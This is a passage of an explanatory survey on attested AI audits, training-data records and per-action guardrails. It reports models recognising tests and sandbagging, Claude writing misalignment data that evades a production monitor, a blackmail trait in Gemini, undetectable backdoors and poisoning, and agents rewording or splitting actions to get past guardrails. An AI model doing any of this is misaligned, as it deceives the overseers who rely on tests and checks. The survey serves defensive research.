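2. **Audit.** The developer sends M_q to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the test program and questions, all encrypted. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either party's code from tampering with the measurements. It releases only the overall score R and publishes a signed record in a transparency log, a permanent public ledger.
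3. **Inference.** A third TEE fetches the audit record and includes it in its own quote. It loads the developer's model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with a signature that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and R.

The published pseudocode mistakenly leaves R out of the audit signature. It signs only the hashes of the model and the test, although the signature described in the text also covers R. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, a dishonest host could attach any score to a genuine signature.

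Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no access to GPUs, so the researchers tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on CPU cores, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and XSum measures how closely a model's summaries resemble reference summaries. Only ToxicChat tests safety. It consists of messages from real users, including some jailbreak attempts, and a classifier judged whether the model's replies were toxic.

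| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

A token is a word or fragment of a word. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences between the first three columns to randomness in how the model picks its words. The GPU run used more precise weights and a different limit on input length.

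The enclave was 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores, but it needed a larger machine, so it cost 2.2 times as much. By the paper's own prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary CPU with a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a toxicity reply of the maximum 256 tokens took over two minutes.

Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of a few percent for well-configured inference on recent Nvidia GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found clearly higher latency and lower throughput on a single older chip, and recommends that operators measure the overhead for each model instead of assuming it is the same for all.

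### Secret questions for a secret model

A larger trial followed in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google and several outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on an Nvidia H100 in confidential computing mode. One set of prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the private reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The evaluators didn't get the weights, and the design kept their prompts from Google.

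Each side also wanted to keep some of its code secret, but secret code might copy the other side's data out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code that call only functions on an approved list. The list would contain basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send anything over a network.

The trial did not fully achieve this. Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions that the engineers judged too much work to replace, so nobody could check all of the code against the list. The evaluators knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system's exact files from source, because the build process uses private signing keys. A Google service signed and checked the attestation report. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google, which had developed the model under test and ran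 the cloud. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits but publish no scores. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than slow hardware does.

### What 500 clean answers show

Suppose an attested test puts 500 prompts to a model and finds no harmful reply. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of 500 clean replies is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

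*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.00597.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. If the failure rate were above 0.6%, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that. At a million similar requests a day, a 0.6% failure rate would mean about 6,000 harmful replies daily. Lowering the upper bound to one harmful reply a day would take a test of about three million prompts without a failure.

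A short test can still detect common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same standard requires 29,956 prompts. The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur examined had 2,100.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard approximation. If each template yields *m* prompts whose results have correlation ρ, then *n* prompts provide about as much information as

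*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 templates of 25 prompts each and ρ = 0.1, the 500 prompts count as only 147. The upper bound rises to about 2%, or 20,000 harmful replies a day.

A language model's output is also partly random, so one reply to a prompt doesn't show what other replies the model might give. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the full version of Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always produced the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. A test that sends each request once therefore gives little idea of what a user can get by repeating it.

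### When users' requests differ from the test

Even the 0.6% bound holds only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on every request in Swahili and on no others. A test without Swahili prompts will find no failures, however long it is, but a service that receives mostly Swahili requests will fail most of the time. Kaur argues more generally that a clean test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test prompts to the requests a service receives.

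Kaur also compared two public safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real queries to chatbots. On a scale based on shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

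Small changes in wording can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

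Attackers deliberately search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Even if only one prompt in ten million works, an attacker who has found it can use it repeatedly and share it.

### Getting more evidence from each run

Testers can learn more from 500 samples if they can use the model's weights. Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures by deliberately making a model less safe. They add a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes harmful replies more common, and sample *k* replies *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ from the altered model. They then correct for the alteration:

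estimated risk = (1/*k*) Σ*ᵢ* *h*(*xᵢ*) · *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

*h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the original model gives that reply, and *q* is the probability that the altered model gives it. A harmful reply that the original would almost never give therefore adds very little to the estimate. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers rarely give outsiders. In a TEE, the auditor's program could use the weights without revealing them to the auditor.

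A tester can also use a small test to estimate the risk in a larger set of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful reply, then used the ten riskiest requests to predict the highest risk in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source, so it can compensate for a small test but not for one that omits a type of request, such as requests in Swahili.

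A test of resistance to deliberate attacks can include an attacker. Kaur considers an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean replies to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if a procedure succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. Testers therefore have to try their procedure on models they already know to be unsafe, and few publish the results.

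An automated attacker is a program, so a TEE can measure it and sign its result as it would for any other test. The signature would show that this attacker found no harmful reply with this amount of computing time, but not that next year's attackers will also fail.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in use if it can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test as more test-like than a random conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Much stronger models have appeared since. A model can also hide a dangerous ability by answering badly on purpose, and Kaur notes that this would make a clean result less informative than the formulas suggest.

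Attestation prevents a provider from substituting a safer model during audits. But it doesn't reveal whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, because the model's hash stays the same.

A TEE could help auditors make tests harder for a model to recognise. With users' consent, a measured program could replay real requests as test items without showing them to the auditor or the developer. An auditor could also mix test prompts into live traffic. Both methods would work best for everyday failures, because a request for help with a nerve agent is rare in real traffic and may look like a test wherever it appears.

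### Leaked questions and chosen results

Scores can also rise because a model was trained on the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of this for about half of 31 models. Attestation helps more with this problem than with most others, because a TEE can keep the questions secret while proving which ones the model answered. But the questions have to be secret from the start, and MMLU and ToxicChat were public long before Schnabl and colleagues ran them in an enclave. Scores also leak some information, because a developer who can submit many versions of a model will learn which changes raise the score.

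The same developer can test many versions and publish only the best result. According to Trask and colleagues, one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the top scorer. Suppose each of 27 versions fails on 0.6% of prompts. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 500 prompts without a failure. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes and gets a genuine quote is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

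A public log of every run would expose this practice, but only if developers can't run the test without making an entry. The auditor can enforce this by keeping the questions secret and encrypting them so that only one measured program can read them. That program would record the model's hash in the log before decrypting anything. The entry has to come first because, in the design of Trask and colleagues, the party that hosts the enclave can switch it off at any time. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues produces the signed record of the model's hash only at the end, so an abandoned audit would not reveal which model was doing badly.

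The auditor also has to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. Kaur recommends that testers register the types of harm, the sampling method and the pass mark before the test. A hash of this plan could go into the log too. None of these measures stops a developer from practising with similar questions on an ordinary computer, which leaves no record.

### An audited copy and the deployed model

Schnabl and colleagues tested a copy of the model with rounded weights because the enclave couldn't hold the original. They treat the copy's score as a valid approximation of the original's, although the signature shows only that a stated program made the copy.

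The evidence for the approximation is limited. In a separate experiment, 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies to 500 prompts each. With so few toxic replies, the 95% interval for the 4-bit version runs from roughly 1% to 4%, so one version could be twice as toxic as another without the test detecting it. The versions also differed on the multiple-choice questions, where the 2-bit version gave many more unusable answers.

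The remedy is to test the exact file that will serve users, with the same standing instructions and guardrails. Confidential GPUs make this practical for much larger models than the Nitro prototype could hold. The hash check at the inference step ties each reply to the tested file. If a provider doesn't serve its model from a TEE, outsiders can only look for signs of a change in the replies, a method called fingerprinting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists fingerprinting among its research priorities because nobody yet understands its limits well.

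### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A developer, or someone who has tampered with the training, may also hide a backdoor in the model, which then behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how to give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model, as long as standard digital signatures are secure.

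In their construction, the altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature under the attacker's key. If so, it gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The attacker can hide the signature in tiny changes to an ordinary input. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Adding more questions, keeping them secret or logging every run doesn't help, because the altered classifier gets the same score as the original on any test the tester can feasibly write.

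A TEE could still let the auditor look for this kind of backdoor. The theorem assumes that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, but an audit program inside a TEE can examine the weights, where the signature check may be visible.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that someone with the complete weights and training data can't detect. They proved this only for certain simple networks with random features, under further cryptographic assumptions, so it is not known whether anyone could do the same to a large language model. The attacker plants the backdoor in these networks by changing only the random numbers used in training. An inspector can't find the change in the finished weights, but an attested training program that drew its own random numbers would prevent it.

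## Signed records of training data and training runs

Customers and regulators may ask how a developer made a model, as well as how the finished model performs on tests. For example, they may ask which data went in, which earlier model it started from, and how much computing the training took. They can rarely tell from the weights alone, but a TEE can sign a record of the training run, just as it signs a test score.

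### Guessing the training data from the weights

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) brought property attestation to machine learning, starting with claims about the make-up of a dataset, such as that half the people in it are women. Draft laws in the United States and the European Union had begun to call for this kind of evidence from developers. Privacy law or commercial interest may prevent a developer from handing over the data itself as evidence.

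Their first method adapts a privacy attack that infers the make-up of the training data from a model. The developer gives the verifier the weights but not the data. The verifier trains many small "shadow models" on its own data, some on datasets with the required share of women and some on datasets without it. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart by their first-layer weights, and applies it to the developer's model.

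The method works only for extreme proportions. Duddu and colleagues set the classifier to accept about 5% of false claims. On census data, it then accepted every honest claim that the training data contained no women or only women. When the required share of women was 50%, and anything from 40 to 60% counted as a match, it accepted only 13% of honest claims.

A dishonest developer can also try to fool the classifier by making small changes to the model's first layer. On a dataset of citations between papers, this worked every time. Training the classifier on doctored models reduced the success rate there to zero, but for some shares in the census data, about a third of the doctored models still passed.

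The second method uses cryptography. The developer splits every number *x* in the data into two parts with *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ (mod *Q*). Each part looks random by itself. Two servers, run by companies that must not collude, receive one part each. Together they count the records and retrain the model without either seeing the data. The result is exact, but retraining one small classifier took 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 gigabytes between the servers. As a compromise, the researchers proposed using the classifier first and keeping the cryptographic method for developers who appeal a rejection.

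A program in a TEE can count the women in a dataset exactly and with little computation. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, an early account of the work that became Laminator, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) report training a small image classifier in an enclave in 514 seconds and producing the attestation in 0.005 seconds. They point out that a signed statement about a dataset means little without a second one showing that the developer trained the model on that dataset.

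### What PAL\*M records

PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues published in January 2026, extends such records to large generative models. It runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, with an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. For each operation, a definition states the inputs, the outputs and the relation between them:

| Operation | Relation that the record asserts | What the record hashes |
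|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | *D*′ = PreProc(*D*) | Original and processed datasets |
| Attribute distribution | *A* = Dist(*D*) | Dataset and the resulting statistics |
| Training | *M* = Train(*D*, settings, architecture, tokenizer) | All four inputs and the finished model |
| Optimisation, such as fine-tuning or quantisation | *M*′ = Opt(*M*, settings, tokenizer, any adapter or new data) | Type of optimisation, all inputs and the new model |
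| Evaluation | Score = Eval(*M*, tokenizer, test set) | Model, tokenizer, test set and score |

The tokenizer splits text into tokens. If an operation uses the GPU, the record includes the GPU's own attestation. Asad and Grunseid explain that on machines with several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the links between them, and a GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation succeeds.

Most verifiers get involved long after training has finished, so they cannot supply a nonce. Whoever requests the run keeps the quote and passes it on to them. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the nonce from a timestamp.

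### Hashing a dataset in any order

Training datasets are often too large for memory, so common software uses memory mapping, which leaves the file on disk and reads each record when the training program needs it. Laminator loads each file whole into protected memory so that the host can't swap it for another. PAL\*M can't do that with such large files, so it hashes each record when it is used.

An ordinary hash chain would not work here, because training programs read records in random order and every order would give a different result. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which depends on the records and how often each occurs, but not on their order. The program turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a prime *q*:

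MSH(*D*) = ∏*ᵢ* *h*(*dᵢ*) (mod *q*)

Suppose three records hash to 5, 7 and 11, and the prime *q* is 101. Then 5 · 7 · 11 = 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101. Multiplying in any other order also gives 82. If the host supplies the first record twice and withholds the second, the product is 5 · 5 · 11 = 275, or 73 modulo 101, and the verifier notices the difference. With a prime this small, an attacker would soon find other records that multiply to 82. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, and the hash's security depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms.

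This version does not detect a host that reorders the records. When the program asks for record 1, the host could return record 3, and later return record 1 in place of record 3. The product would still be 82, but the host would have chosen the training order, which can affect properties of the model such as fairness. PAL\*M fixes this by hashing each record together with the index that the program requested, *h*(*dᵢ* ‖ *i*).

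Suppose hashing records 1, 2 and 3 with their correct indices gives 5, 7 and 11. After the swap, the program hashes record 3 with index 1 and record 1 with index 3. These new inputs give unrelated values, say 20 and 36. The product becomes 20 · 7 · 36 = 5,040, or 91 modulo 101, which no longer matches the original. The program can still read the records in any order, because each index stays with its record.

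Dataset publishers usually announce an ordinary hash of the file, so PAL\*M has a separate operation that computes this hash and its own from the same data and signs the pair. The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. For jobs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets a program check a single record with work that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

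### What the records cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead as a share of the new total time, which makes it look smaller than the usual comparison with the original time. Recalculated against the original time, their measurements give these increases:

| Job | Dataset in memory | Memory-mapped dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a collection of books | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preprocessing 1% of that collection | 0.4% | 60% |
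| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 2.5% | 13% |

The baseline already runs on the protected machine, so these figures leave out the slowdown from the protection itself.

Multiset hashing takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record for every task. Fine-tuning Llama takes 311 milliseconds per record, so hashing adds less than 1%. The overhead is large for simple statistics, which take under 4 milliseconds per record, but a developer needs to compute them only once per dataset. A multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead by 47%. However, the tested version's running time varies with its input, which could leak information about private data, so it is recommended only for public datasets.

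In return, memory mapping reduced the memory taken up by GPT-2's dataset from 2.74 gigabytes to 0.04. That run used a single GPU for about seven hours, whereas large laboratories spread training over thousands of GPUs in many machines. The hash suits this arrangement because multiplying the machines' partial results gives the product for the whole dataset. In the toy example, one machine could compute 5 · 7 = 35 and another could contribute 11. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how a verifier should deal with corrupted machines or check so many records, so the GPT-2 figures don't show what resources attesting a frontier training run would require.

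### A formal check of the protocol

The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In their model, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machines, but can't break the cryptography. Tamarin confirmed, for example, that a verifier accepts a quote only if the stated output came from the stated operation on the stated input. Checking each of the four variants, with datasets in memory or on disk and with public or secret outputs, took less than 90 seconds.

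The Tamarin model assumes that two runs with equal dataset hashes must have read the same sequence of records; Tamarin did not prove this. Training in the model also reads the records in order, whereas real training programs shuffle them. A separate proof on paper covers shuffled reading. It shows that a host that supplied a wrong record and still matched the hash would have found two different collections with the same hash.

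All of this concerns the protocol's messages. It doesn't cover the Python code that hashes the data and trains the model, or changes during the run. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, notes that an attacker may load a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after the machine has been measured, or corrupt the weights in memory. The risk is practical because long training runs stop and resume from checkpoints. The thesis presents a monitor called EVOLVE, which watches which parts of a program write to its output. So far the demonstration covers a system that routes inputs between classifiers.

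### Chains over a model's life

Single records become more useful when they share hashes. Suppose a company filters a dataset *D*, trains a model on the result *D*′, fine-tunes it on medical dialogues *F*, quantises it and puts it into service. Leaving out the settings and tokenizers, the records contain:

1. Filtering: H(*D*), H(*D*′)
2. Training: H(*D*′), H(*M*₀)
3. Fine-tuning: H(*M*₀), H(*F*), H(*M*₁)
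4. Quantisation: H(*M*₁), H(*M*₂)
5. Reply: H(*M*₂), H(*x*), H(*r*)

A clinic that receives reply *r* can follow the hashes back to *D*. It doesn't need the data or the weights, but it must check the quote for every step and know what each measured program does. If the company fine-tuned the model again without recording it, the hash in step 4 would not match any hash from an earlier step.

The chain of signed records goes back only to the first attested step. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested fine-tuning on published models from Meta, Google and Microsoft. The resulting records identify each parent model by its hash but contain nothing about how its maker trained it.

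### Screened data and a misaligned model

A developer might want to use the chain to argue that a model should be safe because a safety filter removed harmful examples from the data and the developer trained the model only on what was left. The chain can establish that the filtering and training happened this way, but several experiments from 2026 contradict the inference that the model should therefore be safe.

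*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the data screening at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The researchers had a Claude model write fine-tuning examples intended to make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue harmful aims or behave badly in general. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to the one Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

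The contest deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences. But an attested filter may give an attacker the same advantage. Verifiers need to know which filter ran, and if its code and weights are public, anyone who supplies training data can practise getting past it. Keeping the filter secret makes practice harder, but verifiers then have to trust someone else's judgement of its quality. In either case, if an attacker's data gets through and misaligns the model, the signatures on the chain will still be genuine.

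Filtering also fails without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained on example responses. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail someone in a contrived test, came largely from the "teacher", the model that had written the examples. For certain small sets of prompts, the trait disappeared when a different teacher answered them, but not when the prompts were deleted. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining data carry such traits. Their result suggests that a training record should name the model that wrote the data, as well as describe any filtering. An attested inference step could prove which model wrote it.

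Approving datasets one at a time is also unreliable. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean data of the same kind. In a harmless test, the poison was meant to make a small model answer in German. A model trained only on the poisoned examples never did so. After the researchers added twenty times as many clean examples, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing a trigger and on none of the others. In another experiment, clean data raised the rate of misaligned replies under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, with no such rise under an ordinary instruction.

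Clarke and colleagues propose that this happens because the poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so nothing in them shows that the behaviour depends on the trigger rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger do show this. They worked mostly with two small language models and data they made themselves, and have not tested larger models or training from scratch.

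Separate attestations of two datasets therefore don't show that the combination is safe. Suppose one auditor trains a test model on dataset *A*, finds nothing wrong and signs H(*A*), and another does the same for *B*. A developer who trains on both can end up with a backdoored model even though both certificates are valid. The auditor has to assess the complete mixture, and reassess it whenever it changes.

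### Claims that a history supports

Training records give strong evidence for claims about a model's training history. The simplest such claim is that one model descends from another. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, certifiers can use its hash to find every attested model with that dataset in its chain of records and withdraw those models' certificates. Showing that a model does not descend from a competitor's requires an unbroken chain of records back to its random starting weights.

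Proving that a dataset was excluded requires the same unbroken chain, plus a measured program that searches every dataset in the chain for the excluded records and signs the result. PAL\*M doesn't define this operation, but its design allows developers to add new ones. An exact search could show that the training data contained no copies of the excluded records, but it would miss paraphrases and text written by another model that had learned from them.

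A limit on computing power is easier to check, because the amount of computation follows from the size of the model and the data. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter and token. The GPT-2 run covered about 572,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which gives

6 × 124 million × 586 million ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

For a fine-tuned model, the verifier has to add up all the steps in the chain. The total leaves out runs the developer discarded and the training of any teacher model that generated the data.

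With differential privacy, the training procedure also guarantees something about the finished model. The program limits how strongly each record can affect an update of the weights and then adds random noise. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models, this ensures that

Pr[Train(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[Train(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ,

where small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. Nobody can tell from the finished weights whether the developer really added the noise, so a signed record is valuable here.

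*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes how to produce a signed record of a training run with older GPUs that have no confidential mode. A TEE on the CPU draws the noise for differential privacy and updates the model, while the untrusted GPU does the heavy calculations. The TEE checks the GPU's work by repeating a random selection of these calculations. If it rechecks each result with a probability of 1%, a GPU that falsifies 300 results has a 95% chance of being caught, but one that falsifies a single result will probably go undetected.

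The guarantee limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It also limits the effect of one poisoned record, but this protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With δ = 0, the factor *e*^ε becomes *e*^(*k*ε) for *k* records. The backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' main experiment required about 500 poisoned examples. Even with ε = 0.1, the factor for 500 records is *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for the guarantee to rule out any effect.

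## Guarantees for a single answer or action

A clinic deciding whether to act on one reply, or a bank deciding whether to release one payment, mainly needs evidence about that reply or payment, whereas proofs, test scores and training records all describe the model. A provider can supply this evidence by running every output through a known check and having the hardware sign a statement that the check ran. The provider can then keep the model secret and replace it without repeating an audit.

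This approach suits agents, models that act through tools such as a mail program or a payment service. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an agent can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what the agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A signed check of a single action avoids that problem, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the check.

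### Signing that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail system puts a developer's private agent inside a public wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper at start-up, including the guardrail and its settings, before the developer loads the agent. The agent can reach a language model only through a local server run by the wrapper, so every input, tool call and output passes through the guardrail. The hardware then signs a hash of the input and the reply without revealing the agent.

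The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a reply and checks them by searching the web. The average times, in milliseconds, were:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 | 547 | 30% |
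| Writing those replies | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38% |
| Loki check | 15,964 | 20,408 | 28% |
| Writing those replies | 1,930 | 2,408 | 25% |

Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are approximate. Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave must hold a complete operating system and all its software in memory, so it needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that could otherwise run the agent.

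The signature exposed all the tampering that the researchers tried, but the guardrails were much less reliable. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.56. The published figures imply that about 22% of all the content was unsafe, compared with 13% of the content that Llama Guard passed as safe. Loki caught 81% of the false replies but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

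A dishonest developer can do more damage than these error rates suggest. Users must be able to inspect the guardrail, so the developer can inspect it too and practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof with misleading advice. This risk is the main reason they warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. An agent may also get past the guardrail by rewording a blocked reply. If each version independently has a 46% chance of getting through, at least one of three will do so 84% of the time.

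The implementation also has three weaknesses that a user could overlook:

- The TEE doesn't measure the private agent. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text instructions, not executable code.
- Llama Guard itself ran on an outside company's servers, so the signature doesn't cover its weights.
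- The chatbot version leaves the user's question out of the signed data. A signed "No" to "Should I invest all my savings in this?" would also pass verification below the question "Is this investment risky?"

### A payment checked by a solver

A guardrail can only estimate whether a text is harmful, but many actions can be checked exactly. For example, a payment consists of a recipient and an amount, so a spending limit can be written as an inequality. Proof-carrying code, in which whoever receives a program checks a formal proof about it before running it, therefore applies more directly to actions than to a network's weights.

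Suppose an agent has a daily limit of 500, has already paid out 350, and now wants to pay 300. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use this example. Their system accepts only a short structured message from the agent that names an action and its values, so the agent can't argue its case. A fixed program translates the message into formulas and combines them with the current state and the rules:

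spent = 350, limit = 500, new total = spent + 300, new total ≤ limit

A solver looks for values that satisfy all the formulas. There are none, because 650 exceeds 500, so the system refuses the payment. A payment of 150 would bring the total to exactly 500, and the system would allow it. The agent can't raise the limit, because another rule reserves that for privilege level 10 and the agent has level 1.

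Wu and colleagues tested 90 cases with several commercial models acting as the agent. In 30 cases the agent tried to split a large payment into small ones, in 30 it tried to change the limit or its own privileges, and 30 were legitimate. Five models produced valid actions. The solver stopped every attack and did not block any legitimate payments. Rules that checked each payment separately stopped only half of the attacks by four of the models. A language model acting as judge stopped between 43% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, not counting the agent's own work, while the judge took about 15 seconds.

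Every attack in the test tried to break a rule that the researchers had given the solver, so the perfect score doesn't measure protection against other attacks. The researchers describe the experiment as an illustration of the mechanism rather than a representative benchmark.

The method also assumes that each action has exactly one result. Suppose a payment might incur an unknown fee. A payment of 150 would still be consistent with the rules, since the fee could be zero, but a fee of 5 would put the total over the limit. A safe check has to cover every fee the provider might charge.

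### A payment with a proof attached

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to prove that an action is safe whatever its outcome. The parties write a condition *C* that must hold throughout the task. Each tool comes with a model *D* of all the states that it might produce, including states partway through the operation. Before making call *i* from state *s*, the agent must prove:

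for every state *s*′, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) then *C*(*s*′)

The agent may not see the whole state, so the proof must hold for every starting state that satisfies *C* and is consistent with what the agent can see. The proof must also show that the tool's model covers the requested call. Otherwise the formula could be true only because the model describes no outcomes for that call.

A program called the Airlock controls the tools and the payment credentials. It constructs the statement to be proved and checks the agent's proof in Lean. Before signing the contract, both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running. As with other attested checkers, they need to examine the Airlock only once.

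With the same limit of 500 and 350 already reserved, a payment proceeds as follows:

1. The agent asks to pay 300. The Airlock asks for a proof that 350 + 300 ≤ 500. No such proof exists, so the Airlock rejects whatever the agent submits and returns an error.
2. The agent reduces the payment to 150. Lean's automatic tools can prove that 350 + 150 ≤ 500.
3. The Airlock records a reservation of 150 under a new identifier. Only then does it ask the payment provider for a single-use card with a limit of 150.
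4. The merchant charges the card. If the connection fails, the Airlock tries again with the same identifier, so the provider doesn't issue a second card.
5. The accepted proof expires after one use. The next payment needs a new proof based on a ledger that now stands at 500.

Recording the reservation first closes a loophole. If the Airlock waited for receipts, the agent could obtain several cards before the first charge appeared. With reservations, every payment *j* satisfies

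amount charged*ⱼ* ≤ card limit*ⱼ* ≤ amount reserved*ⱼ*.

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged can't exceed the total reserved, which the proofs keep within 500. This holds even for charges that arrive after the contract ends.

The state may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the agent has to prove that the call will remain safe for a stated number of the Airlock's steps. If the Airlock takes more steps than that before the call can run, the request expires.

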